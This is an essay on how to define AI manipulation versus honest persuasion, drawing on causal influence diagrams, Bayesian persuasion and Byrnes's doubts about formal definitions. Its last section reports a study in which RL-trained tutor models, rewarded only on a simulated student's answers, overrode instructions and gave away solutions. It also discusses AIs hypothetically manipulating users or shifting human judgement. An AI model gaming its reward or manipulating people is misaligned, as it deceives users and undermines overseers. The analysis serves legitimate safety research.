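Someone might reply that by signing up for the course, students consented to their tutor's methods, including the ones they don't notice. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. The flatterer's customers did not ask to be influenced.

Consent can't be necessary for innocent influence, though. If someone says they take antibiotics for colds, a friend doesn't need permission to change their mind by explaining why that doesn't work. Most children never agreed to go to school, but their teachers don't manipulate them merely by teaching.

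Agreeing to a goal also doesn't mean agreeing to every way of reaching it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness coach who gives a client scientific evidence for exercising more but also shames the client about their body. The client agreed to coaching but probably not to the shaming. The coach could ask for consent to each method separately, but some harmless methods, such as the tutor pretending not to know the answer, stop working if the person hears about them first.

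Defining manipulation by the absence of consent also risks circularity. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, so the definition would first have to exclude consent obtained by manipulation. For example, a flatterer could charm customers into ticking a box to accept "personalised service".

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like a system to affect them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. They acknowledge that a platform's interests can conflict with its users' wishes and that it may be unethical to respect some of those wishes. Asking afterwards has another drawback, because customers who now believe in the face cream because of the flattery will probably say they are glad to have found it.

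### Influence that bypasses reason

A different proposal is that manipulators avoid or damage a person's reasoning, whether or not the person notices. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, a system's message is manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of these reasons:

- the message bypassed the person's rational deliberation
- the person has adopted a faulty mental state
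- the person faces a cost from the system for not doing what it says.

This definition requires neither intent nor covertness, so it can cover nagging and guilt trips. It also classifies the tutor and the flatterer correctly. Both benefit from how people respond to them, but the tutor's students follow an explanation, while the flatterer's customers respond to compliments instead of thinking about the cream.

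A small change to the tutor can be enough to meet the definition. If it withdraws its praise from students who skip their homework, it penalises them. Kenton and colleagues admit that the definition is broad and may include graphic images of the dangers of smoking, stories that play on the emotions, and jokes that briefly create a false belief. For safety, they would still rather know about all such behaviour. That is sensible when monitoring an AI system, but it means that a positive result is a reason to look more closely and doesn't establish manipulation.

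It is also hard to say what "bypassing" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several readings:

- If bypassing means leaving reasoning out completely, as people imagine that subliminal advertising does, then charm and guilt trips don't count, because their targets still deliberate.
- If it means adding any influence that isn't a reason, then it includes dressing up for a job interview, which says little about what someone is like the rest of the time.
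- If appeals to emotion can be rational, the definition has to say which ones are, and that is close to the question it was supposed to answer.

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define rational persuasion and manipulation by the content of the message. Rationally persuasive output is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. Neither definition depends on what the system gains, so the tutor and the flatterer can be classified differently even though they earn the same reward.

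El-Sayed and colleagues allow emotion a place in rational thought, and they accept that rational persuasion can cause harm. For example, someone who doesn't know about a child's allergy might be persuaded, for good reasons, to give the child a nutritious meal that contains the allergen. They also concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", because a single conversation, like the fitness coach's, often contains both kinds of influence.

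*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, builds on these definitions to test a language model. According to the paper, rational persuasion has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation deliberately circumvents or weakens the person's ability to reason. The paper calls this damage to reasoning "process harm" and distinguishes it from "outcome harm", which depends on whether the new belief or behaviour is bad for the person. The truthful flatterer therefore does process harm even when the cream is good.

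The requirement of transparent goals is awkward for the advocate, because a person may not know that the assistant earns a reward for convincing them, even though its explanation of colds would withstand any scrutiny. But the idea of withstanding scrutiny suggests a useful test: whether the influence would still work on someone who was not susceptible to the questionable part of it.

### A test that removes the weakness

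To make this test formal, we can split the path from the agent's decision to the person's belief into two routes. One passes through the evidence the person takes in. The other passes through a weakness $W$, such as a liking for compliments. We then keep the agent's policy $\pi$ but let the weakness, and only the weakness, behave as though the agent had done nothing. Write $\mathcal{U}_{W_0}$ for the reward in that case. The share of the agent's gain that survives is

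$$s = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U}_{W_0} \mid \pi\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \text{nothing}\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \pi\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \text{nothing}\,]}.$$

The tutor gets a reward of 0.8 by teaching and 0.4 by doing nothing. Its explanation doesn't depend on students' liking for compliments, so it still gets 0.8 with that route switched off, and $s = 1$. The flatterer's reward falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so $s = 0$. If the fitness coach also raises the proportion of clients who exercise from 0.4 to 0.8, and half of the increase comes from shaming, then $s = 0.5$, which seems fair for a conversation that mixes the two kinds of influence.

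Another way to remove a weakness is to imagine a different person, as Ward and colleagues do with the user who is immune to addictive content. They offer this only as an example of an intervention, a change to one of the functions in a model. Using it as a test for manipulation is an inference from their example, but the test does separate the helpful policy, which still earns 1, from the manipulative one, which earns 0.

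The split also suggests a better use of path-specific objectives. When the designer treated the student's belief as delicate, the tutor had no reason to teach. If the designer treats only the liking for compliments as delicate, the tutor still earns 0.8 for a lesson and 0.4 for silence, so it keeps its incentive to teach. The flatterer earns 0.4 whether it flatters or stays silent, so it no longer has an incentive to flatter. This objective would still be hard to calculate.

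The test can miss unnecessary flattery. Imagine a sales assistant that gives every customer both good evidence and compliments, when either would have been enough. It would sell just as much without the compliments, so $s = 1$. But it would also have made the same sales with the compliments alone, and a customer might reasonably want to know that, even if one could say that the compliments manipulated nobody because the sales didn't depend on them.

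Spaced review causes a more serious problem. Suppose eight students in ten understand a lesson, but three of them forget it before the exam unless the tutor reviews it. The review raises the proportion of correct answers from 0.5 to 0.8. If students never forgot anything, they would score 0.8 without the review, so it would have no effect. The test therefore classes spaced review with flattery.

Susser and colleagues' distinction between exploiting a weakness and correcting it suggests adding a test of whether the influence moves people towards or away from what they would have believed without the weakness. The review moves the class from 0.5 to 0.8, where students with perfect memories would be. Flattery moves customers from 0.4 to 0.8, while customers unmoved by compliments would have stayed at 0.4. Flattery fails the test even if the cream is good, because those customers have heard no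 evidence that it is.

The repaired test also covers the man who tells his sister about real plane crashes. She would have flown to the wedding if she didn't tend to dwell on vivid examples, and his stories move her away from that choice. The test resembles Noggle's recent "Mistake Account", summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which holds that manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state, as in his earlier account, or giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement.

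### Who decides what counts as a weakness

The modeller has to label which parts of a person's psychology are weaknesses, because this can't be worked out from the numbers in the model. If a modeller labelled the student's understanding of an explanation a weakness and the customer's liking for compliments evidence, the test would classify the tutor as manipulative but not the flatterer. The condition about truth also needed an extra label, but people who agree about fractions will agree on which belief is true, whereas they may disagree about which parts of a person's psychology are weaknesses.

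A post by Ward, Everitt and colleagues gave appeals to biases and emotions as examples of covert influence. A reader similarly objected that anything could appeal to the biases and emotions of the wrong person, so it is hard to classify influence as covert without relying on subjective judgement or social norms.

Published accounts also differ on what counts as manipulation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studies how AI agents influence one another, lists flattery, appeals to credible experts and claims that a request is common practice separately from manipulation. It reserves "manipulation" for exploiting biases and shortcuts, such as the sunk cost fallacy (the tendency to continue with something because one has already invested in it), to undermine another agent's ability to decide for itself. But Susser and colleagues include the urge to follow the crowd among the biases that manipulators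 exploit. Mental shortcuts can also be useful. El-Sayed and colleagues cite Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that intuition and simple rules can lead to better decisions than complex analysis when a situation is uncertain.

A smoker who already knows the statistics sees an accurate photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, feels afraid and quits. If the fear is the weakness, a smoker without it would have kept smoking, and the photograph moves people away from that choice. If the weakness is a tendency to ignore distant dangers, a smoker without it would already have quit, and the photograph makes up for the weakness. The second description seems more natural, given how dangerous smoking is. But choosing it means deciding how frightened a smoker ought to be, as well as whether the photograph is accurate.

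Memorable stories raise the same issue in the classroom. Leung (2026), in *Memory Manipulation*, cites an experiment in which statistics changed people's beliefs more than stories did at first. A day later, people recalled the stories far more often, and the stories had kept more of their effect. A tutor who explains fractions with a story about sharing a cake uses this to bring students closer to what they would know with perfect memories. A history tutor who tells a gripping story about one very unusual soldier may have the opposite effect, if students remember him and forget the figures for everyone else. Both tutors use the same technique and rely on the same psychology, so the difference in effect depends on whether the story is representative.

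Trust in authority is harder to classify. Suppose students believe that one half plus one third is five sixths only because the tutor says so. The tutor's word would have no effect without their trust, but trusting a reliable tutor is sensible. A better comparison is with students whose trust matches the tutor's record. If the tutor is right 99% of the time, those students would also believe the answer. If the tutor is right only 60% of the time but always sounds certain, the real students may believe the answer much more strongly than they should.

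Carroll and colleagues suggest that language models might learn to sound authoritative because human raters approve of it, even when the content is wrong. Whether students' trust in a language model tutor is a weakness therefore depends on how often the tutor is right, so a condition meant to cover only how the influence works also depends partly on whether the tutor's claims are true.

### A prosecutor and a rational judge

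Now suppose the person has no weaknesses. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) describes a prosecutor trying to convince a judge that a defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The prosecutor wants only convictions. He decides in advance how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

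His best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are not. When the judge hears that the investigation points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

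This makes her indifferent between the two verdicts, and by assumption she then chooses the one the prosecutor prefers. (He could make her strictly prefer to convict by implicating slightly fewer innocent people.) She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

The judge is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 she acquits, 70 in total. Without any investigation, she would have acquitted everyone and also been right about 70. The investigation therefore gets the prosecutor 60 convictions without making her decisions more accurate overall. If he had chosen an investigation that revealed everything, she would have convicted 30 people and been right about all 100.

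None of the conditions about means applies to this prosecutor. He hides nothing from the judge, who knows he designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. He misreports nothing and exploits no bias. His evidence withstands her scrutiny, and there is no weakness for the test to remove. Influence can therefore work entirely through someone's reason and still serve only the influencer.

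It is not obvious whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe this kind of sender as intent on "manipulating her action for his own benefit", but they call what he does persuasion. They apply the same analysis to lobbyists who fund studies and sellers who offer free trials. The prosecutor fails the comparison that Klenk suggests, since someone who wanted the judge to be right would have run the fully revealing investigation. But he fails it because of how he selected the evidence, while the judge reasons about that evidence faultlessly.

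Openness does make some difference here. If the judge didn't know how he had designed the investigation and assumed that it implicated only the guilty, she would convict the same 60 people, but she would be certain of their guilt even though half of them are innocent. A judge who knows the design at least knows that each person she convicts is as likely to be innocent as guilty, and she could press for a better investigation if the rules allowed it.

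### Judges who make mistakes

Economists have since studied what happens when the receiver of the evidence is not fully rational and the sender knows it. Their models of mistaken reasoning can be applied to the same example of the judge, where 30% of defendants are guilty and the prosecutor chooses the investigation to suit her own aims.

Some mistakes protect the person who makes them. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies people who change their beliefs too little. Suppose the judge moves only 70% of the way from her original belief to the one Bayes' rule gives. To make her 50% confident of guilt, the prosecutor needs evidence that would justify about 59%, so he has to implicate fewer innocent people. His best investigation produces about 51 convictions, and she judges about 79 defendants correctly, nine more than the rational judge.

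Other mistakes help the prosecutor. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) covers base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to prior knowledge. If the judge gives half the proper weight to the fact that most defendants are innocent (by taking the square root of the odds), the prosecutor can get about 46 of the 70 innocent defendants convicted. The judge then convicts about 76 defendants in total and reaches the right verdict in about 54 of the 100 cases, whereas acquitting everyone would have been right in 70.

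The most damaging of these mistakes is correlation neglect, which *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) defines as treating related pieces of evidence as though they were independent. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) reports a result by Levy and colleagues that a sender can lead someone who makes this mistake to almost any belief by sending many suitably related signals.

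Suppose a forensic test implicates every guilty defendant and clears only one innocent defendant in ten. A positive result should raise the probability of guilt only from 30% to about 32%. The prosecutor has nine experts report the result of the same test. If the judge counts these as nine separate tests, she raises the probability to about 52% and convicts. Out of 100 defendants, she convicts 93 and reaches the right verdict for only 37, even though every expert told the truth.

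The last column of the table shows what would happen if the judge's mistake were removed but the evidence stayed the same.

| Judge | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 | Convictions with the mistake removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Changes her beliefs too little | 51 | 79 | 51 |
| Neglects the base rate | 76 | 54 | 0 |
| Counts one test nine times | 93 | 37 | 0 |

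The test works well here. It flags only the two prosecutors who rely on a mistake, not the other two, and it does so without any dispute over labels because Bayes' rule defines how the judge should have used the evidence. There is no comparable rule for how much fear a photograph of a lung should cause or how guilty a daughter should feel about a holiday.

Someone can also reach a true belief by misreading evidence. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) describes people who cannot tell correlation from causation, so any real correlation is enough to convince them that one thing causes another. In its example, a labour union recruits such workers by promising higher wages, and the data and the union's story are enough to persuade them. If unions do raise wages, the workers are right, but the test still counts the influence as exploiting a weakness, as it does when a flatterer sells a good cream.

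Leung's model complicates the idea of a person without weaknesses. The people in it reason perfectly but don't remember everything, and a persuader can make favourable memories easier to recall. They know this and allow for it, so the persuader can't change their average belief but can change how beliefs are spread around it. People with many memories can become almost certain of something false.

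In the simplest case, a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has one memory about it, which supports the correct answer three times in four. People normally recall half of their memories, so a quarter of them recall something favourable and believe the claim with 75% confidence. If the persuader raises the chance of recalling a favourable memory to 80% and lowers the chance of recalling an unfavourable one to 20%, the proportion who reach 75% confidence rises to 40%. The half who recall nothing treat this as evidence against the claim, and their confidence drops from 50% to 35%.

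If the persuader earns a reward only from people who are at least 75% confident, it gains from their uneven recall, and the gain disappears when we make recall even. Leung would say that these people use Bayes' rule correctly throughout. Whether the persuader has exploited a weakness depends on whether we compare them with someone who only reasons perfectly or with someone who also has a perfect memory.

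## The case that no formal definition can draw the line

Every condition so far requires someone to judge, for example, which beliefs are delicate or which parts of a person's psychology are weaknesses. There may be no line between manipulation and honest influence for a formal definition to capture. Byrnes (2026) comes close to saying this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*.

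Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera who studies the brain's algorithms, published the post on 11 May 2026. He wanted to give a future AI with roughly human-like motivations a desire not to manipulate people. For this he needed what the researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition that stays correct even when a very capable system searches it for loopholes. He rejected every candidate he could think of. His current guess is that no such definition exists, or at least none that would help with his problem.

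### Goals that a conversation can change

People who work on AI safety often describe a good AI as one that helps people achieve their goals. If those goals were fixed, manipulation would be fairly easy to define as influence that leads people away from them. But Byrnes points out that people haven't worked out what they want in the long run, and that what they hear affects what they end up wanting. An AI could therefore satisfy someone's goals by changing them first.

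In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) raised a similar worry about corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He argued that if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, there would be no such thing as corrigible behaviour.

Suppose a student plans to study history at university, but her maths tutor's lessons are so absorbing that by the summer she wants to study maths instead, and does. In September she would have rated a history degree at 10 and a maths degree at 6. By the summer she rates history at 5 and maths at 9. The change of degree is worth 6 − 10 = −4 by her September preferences and 9 − 5 = +4 by her summer preferences. If influence is counsel when it serves her goals and manipulation when it works against them, whether the tutor counselled or manipulated her depends on which ratings are used.

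The argument from unsettled goals largely doesn't apply to the original examples of the tutor and the advocate. A student who adds one half and one third incorrectly wants the right answer both before and after the lesson, and that answer is five sixths whatever the student wants. The advocate's listener is in much the same position, since someone with a cold wants to get better both before and after learning that antibiotics won't help.

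But it is hard to limit a tutor's influence to what students believe about arithmetic. A correct lesson on fractions can also make a student like maths or hate it. If students who like maths practise more and score higher, a tutor rewarded only for scores has an instrumental control incentive on how much they like it, as well as on their beliefs.

### A mistaken picture of free will

Byrnes traces the feeling that the distinction is clear, even though it is so hard to define, to the way people picture free will. We find other people unpredictable, and we treat that as part of what they are. Sometimes we can't predict the details of what someone will do but can predict the outcome. An onlooker may not foresee exactly how a man will reach for his mug, but won't be surprised when he drinks the coffee. We then say that he wants the coffee, and we picture the wanting as starting with him. We picture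 ourselves the same way, as selves whose desires have no earlier cause.

On this picture, someone has been manipulated when their action comes from another person's will instead of their own. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, the press seems to be Bob's doing. Explaining our own desires can produce a milder version of this feeling. A person who learns that a hormone from an empty stomach makes them want food may feel slightly controlled by it.

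Everyone's desires have earlier causes, including biology, upbringing and other people's advice. The better an observer can predict a person, the harder it is to find the point where the person's own will takes over. Byrnes suspects that a very capable AI would see people as a system that responds predictably to pushes, much as someone balancing a pile of rocks sees the rocks.

Causal influence diagrams already look a little like this. The tutor makes a decision, and the student's belief follows from the lesson, as the customer's belief follows from the flattery. If manipulation means that an outcome traces back to the other party's choice, the tutor manipulates its student just as the flatterer manipulates its customer. The student's use of reason doesn't separate the two cases, because the model treats that reasoning as part of the function that determines the belief.

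Byrnes thinks people tell such cases apart partly by whether they approve of the influence. They tend to say "counsel" or "inspiration" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't. He adds that the approval should come before the influence, because a brainwashed person will be delighted with the result.

One commenter on the post objected that deception, at least, needs no free will, and described it in terms of what each agent believes and prefers, which is close to Ward and colleagues' definition. Byrnes replied that individual examples need not mention free will, and that he had discussed it partly to make readers take seriously the possibility that no definition exists. He also accepts that a muddled everyday idea can overlap with an exact one, as intuitive physics often does with real physics.

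So the mistake about free will gives a reason to distrust the feeling that a definition of manipulation must exist, but it doesn't prove that there isn't one. The case against definitions rests on the failure of particular candidates, and someone could still find a better one.

### How the person would have changed anyway

Many of the candidate definitions compare the person with how they would have been without the influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* shows why a test for harm needs such a comparison. It discusses Richens and colleagues' definition, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. The simplest baseline is the person as they were at the start, but people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news recommender keeps them informed. The alternative is to estimate how they would have changed without the system,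 which requires deciding what would have taken its place.

Suppose that five of a tutor's ten students want to continue with maths at the start of the year, and five still do at the end. Without a tutor, only three would have wanted to continue, and with the school's former teacher, six would have. Depending on the baseline, the tutor has had no overall effect on the students' plans, won two students for maths, or lost one. Someone must also decide whether studying more maths is good for the students.

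With fractions, nobody doubts that the right answer is better, so only the baseline is open to dispute, but that dispute can still matter. The tutor's lesson leaves eight students in ten with the right idea. If a gifted substitute would otherwise have taught the class and left nine with the right idea, at least one student would have been better off without the tutor's lesson. By the definition from Richens and colleagues, the lesson harmed that student, but calling it manipulation would be absurd. The same problem could arise with the advocate, whose listeners might otherwise have read an excellent leaflet on antibiotics.

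The instrumental control incentive doesn't require this choice because a difference from any one alternative decision is enough. This may be part of its appeal, but the choice is unnecessary only because the incentive doesn't measure whether the influence did any good.

One of the two baselines Byrnes considers for a person's values is what they would be if the AI did nothing. Max Harms used this baseline in a 2024 proposal, which penalised any difference between it and the person's actual values. Harms called this a stopgap, because it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy with someone who would be glad to have their mind changed.

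The other baseline is what the person would conclude after unlimited time to think in good conditions. Influence would count as counsel if it moved them towards that conclusion and as manipulation if it moved them away. This works well for fractions, because anyone who thinks long enough about one half plus one third will get five sixths. But the student choosing between history and maths may never reach a conclusion, or her conclusion may depend on what she thinks about first. Byrnes wonders whether this ideal conclusion is well defined and whether anyone would be happy with it, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to pursue something so abstract.

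A commenter described a third approach that doesn't rely on a single baseline. The AI considers a person's possible future selves after each action it could take, and acts only if those selves would on the whole approve. Most of them would hate a world in which a very persuasive advertisement had led to everything being turned into paperclips, so the AI wouldn't show the advertisement. Most would probably be glad of a lesson on fractions, so the AI could give one.

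Cases with less agreement are harder. An experience might raise how much someone cares about cats, relative to dogs, by 1 unit, when no available experience would lower it. The average change is 0.5 if half of the possible futures include the experience, and 0.1 if only a tenth do. The person's psychology doesn't determine how much weight each future should have, so choosing a baseline means choosing those weights. The commenter acknowledged this difficulty.

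### Separating plans from preferences

Some readers thought Byrnes had made the problem look worse than it is by treating every change of mind alike. k polym suggested holding a person's preferences fixed and looking only at their plans. An AI would then be giving counsel if it truthfully described how it expected each plan to turn out, and manipulating if it distorted its predictions to get the plan it preferred. Changing the person's preferences would need explicit consent. Someone might well agree to start enjoying salads more than burgers, but would want to be asked first.

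Harms made a similar point in defence of his stopgap. He does not object to an AI changing his plan to go to a shop by telling him it is closed, but he does object to one changing how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes had written that even plain facts can change what a person wants. After this exchange, he added a note to the post saying he may have overstated the problem.

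By this standard, the advocate may explain that antibiotics don't cure colds, because the listener still wants to get better and only drops a plan that won't work. If the advocate tells a moving story about a child who died of a resistant infection, the listener may also come to care more about strangers, which is a change of preference. Even if the story is true and the new concern admirable, k polym's rule requires the advocate to ask first.

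The distinction solves only part of the problem. Harms himself worries about an AI that warps his values with a series of facts, and the facts about pig farming could be accurate and relevant to his dinner plans. His rule would also prevent a tutor from getting a student interested in maths if the student would never have become interested otherwise, which is one of the better things teachers do.

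A rule about preferences also assumes that the system distinguishes beliefs from preferences, and Carroll and colleagues warn that it may not. Researchers have found patterns in game-playing agents that correspond to familiar concepts, such as the status of the flag in capture-the-flag. But an AI may use different concepts from people, and its plans may influence people's minds without looking like plans to do so. Translating between its concepts and ours might be too hard to compute, or impossible.

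A tutor trained on test scores might estimate only how likely each student is to answer the next question correctly. That estimate would mix what the student believes about fractions with how much they care about getting them right. An advocate might likewise predict only what a user will say when asked about antibiotics, which depends on the user's belief, their wish for a prescription and their politeness. The definition of intent uses the agent's own model of the world, and in these cases that model has no separate variables for belief and preference. A designer could draw a diagram that separates the two, and it might describe people accurately, but the definition would not use that diagram.

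Under the behavioural version of the definition, an observer can test for intent by giving the tutor a student who already understands fractions and seeing whether it still teaches fractions. This works without finding the tutor's concept of belief, as long as the tutor can tell that the student understands. Testing for a preference is harder because a keen student and a knowledgeable one may both give right answers, and the tutor may respond to both in the same way. The mismatch therefore makes intent harder to establish, but the diagram can still be useful, particularly for ruling out incentives that the reward could not create.

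### Letting people judge

Another reply was that people can tell advice from manipulation case by case, without a definition. One commenter accepted that there is no sharp line but thought existing approaches would probably be adequate, since an AI that reliably follows instructions could be told not to do anything its user would consider manipulative, and to ask about borderline cases.

Byrnes had considered a version of this, in which an AI learns people's overall sense of which interactions are good and which are bad. He thinks this gives up on a definition and relies on human judgement instead. He fears that an AI with a strong goal of its own could gradually shift that judgement while describing each step to itself as helpful advice, though he isn't sure how serious this problem is. He limits the claim to the brain-like systems he works on and doesn't comment on the language models that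 most AI tutors use now.

In the comments, two readers argued over an AI whose goal is a future full of pink ponies and which must never do anything its user would call manipulation. One thought that if the AI honestly answered questions about its methods and the user still came to want ponies, the user must have liked ponies all along. The other expected the AI to look for ways to change the user's mind without the user noticing. Before the change, the user might call the result severe manipulation, even if they no longer would afterwards. The same difference separates the September and summer preferences, but here the AI has an incentive to create it.

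How much this matters depends on whether the system can influence its judges. Experienced teachers who read a sample of a tutor's lessons but never talk to it will probably still be able to recognise flattery in a fractions lesson years from now. Parents who ask the same tutor how to encourage their children are in a weaker position to judge. Human judgement seems good enough when those teachers review the lessons, but Byrnes's worry applies more strongly to the parents.

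### An AI that wants people to understand

Byrnes rejects the proposal that an AI give people relevant information without trying to bring about any particular conclusion, though he finds it attractive and close to the everyday idea of respecting someone's will. Under this proposal, neither the recommender nor the advocate would favor a particular outcome, whether in users' politics or in what anyone thinks about antibiotics.

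His reason is that a useful AI has to care whether people understand it. He mostly has in mind an AI that works out important truths, especially about how to make more powerful AI safe, and explains them to people. An AI with no interest in what its listeners end up believing would explain badly. He would rather have something like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices that people are confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. Such an AI would be deliberately trying to change people's beliefs, and changed beliefs lead to changed desires.

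On this view, the tutor is close to what Byrnes wants from an AI. A tutor with no stake in whether the class understood fractions would have no reason to try a second explanation when the first failed. Similarly, the tutor with the path-specific objective had no reason to teach at all.

As a compromise, one commenter proposed stopping an AI from optimising people's beliefs except in certain permitted ways. For instance, an AI could help a company write the rules for its future models by explaining considerations when asked, without choosing its words for their effect on the final rules. If it thought the company was making a mistake, it could say so openly in a note. A tutor under a similar rule could do its best to make today's lesson clear, but could not plan lessons to influence which degree the student chose. If it thought she would enjoy maths, it could tell her.

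Another commenter suggested letting an AI aim for people to understand the arguments, but not for them to accept the conclusion. Suppose the advocate can either explain how antibiotics work or tell a frightening story. After the explanation, eight listeners in ten understand the argument and seven agree with it. After the story, three understand it and nine agree. An advocate rewarded for listeners' understanding instead of their agreement would choose the explanation over the story. The rule would barely affect the tutor, because a student who understands why one half plus one third makes five sixths will nearly always believe it.

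This seems to be the most promising reply, at least for the advocate. It lets an AI try hard to be understood while removing the reward for getting its way by other means. But the AI could still choose which arguments to explain. It could make sure people fully understand six good arguments for one side and never mention four good arguments for the other. Somebody would have to decide which arguments the rule requires it to explain. The reply also doesn't help with an AI that is sincerely mistaken, since, as another reader observed, someone who believes a conspiracy theory can be just as eager to clear up other people's confusion.

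### Leaving the value judgement as an input

None of these replies gives the kind of definition Byrnes was looking for, but a definition can be useful without deciding everything. Under one causal definition of fairness, for example, a program's decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had some sensitive attribute of theirs been different. That is, the decision must not respond to the attribute, in the sense used for response incentives. The definition leaves open which attributes are sensitive, so a legislature, a court or a university has to choose them, and might include race but not musical ability. Once it has chosen, the definition can reveal influences that are easy to miss, as with the program that responded to race through applicants' schools.

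A definition of manipulation could work in the same way. Its inputs would be a list of states that a system may not gain by changing, or of routes it may not use, and a baseline if the definition also measured harm. Delicate states and the weakness $W$ are already inputs of this kind. The definition would then determine whether the system had an incentive on anything in the list and whether it intentionally acted on that incentive.

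Suppose two schools use the same tutor. An ordinary school lists students' choice of degree but not their beliefs about fractions. A specialist maths academy, whose students enrolled hoping to become mathematicians, lists neither. If the tutor intentionally increases its reward by making students keener on maths degrees, the definition classes this as manipulation at the ordinary school but not at the academy. It doesn't class the fractions lesson as manipulation at either school. Someone who thinks the academy is wrong can object to the omission of degree choice from its list without disputing the diagram or the calculations.

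This answers the complaint that a definition hides a value judgement, since the judgement is now written down where anyone can challenge it. It is less convincing as an answer to Byrnes. A program that predicts grades has little opportunity to change which attributes the law protects, whereas a tutor that talks to students, parents and teachers every day could change what they think belongs on the list, and might gain by doing so. The school could write the list before the tutor meets anyone, but people also learn things that give them good reason to revise it. Leaving the revisions to people the tutor doesn't talk to would help.

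## What tutors do when they are rewarded for test scores

In the ten-student model, the tutor can only teach or do nothing, so it has to teach to raise scores. Real tutors can also give away answers or drill students on last year's questions, and a dishonest human tutor can fill in the answer sheets. If rewarding scores reliably led to teaching despite these options, the tutor would be a clear counterexample to the incentive-based criterion. If tutors often did something else instead, the criterion could still be a useful warning, even if it fails as a definition.

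### A tutor trained on a simulated student's answers

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used reinforcement learning to turn a language model with 7 billion parameters into a maths tutor. The student was another language model, which could solve about a quarter of the problems without help. After each conversation, the student wrote eight solutions to the problem they had discussed. A third model then judged whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether its manner suited a teacher. The reward was

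$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda.$$

The term $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of the eight solutions that were correct, and $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if every verdict on the teaching was favourable and 0 otherwise. The penalty for an unfavourable verdict is $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, only the student's answers count. With $\lambda = 1.5$, a conversation that the judge rejects earns at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is less than the 0 the tutor would earn from an approved conversation after which the student got everything wrong.

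The table gives the results on 500 problems that the tutors had not seen in training, with a different model as judge.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Penalty of 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
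| Penalty of 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

All of these tutors had instructions never to reveal the answer. Training that rewarded them based only on the student's answers overrode this instruction and tripled the rate at which they gave the answer away. Some tutors wrote out the whole solution, while others left the student a token step, such as adding 2 and 3.

Stating the answer was rewarded because the student model took its final test on the same problem with the conversation still in view, so it could copy the answer. The tutoring changed only the text the student model was given, not the model itself. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the tutors on real students.

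All of these tutors have an incentive to change the student's answers, with or without a penalty. That incentive does not distinguish the tutor that gave away nine in ten solutions from the one that gave away about one in twenty.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues separated them with a judgement about good teaching, which they wrote into the judge's instructions. The judge had to reject tutors that solved key steps without involving the student, talked more than the student, or sent very long messages.

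Those instructions did not mention whether the tutor was right, and one of the paper's examples suggests that this matters. In the problem, someone using a calculator presses the square root key instead of the squaring key and gets 9. The student has to find what the right key would have given. The original number was 81, so the answer is 81 squared, or 6,561. The tutor, trained with a penalty of 0.75, patiently leads the student to 81 and confirms that this is the answer. The paper presents the conversation as good guidance. Its example of bad teaching on the same problem comes from another model, which works out 6,561 and tells the student.

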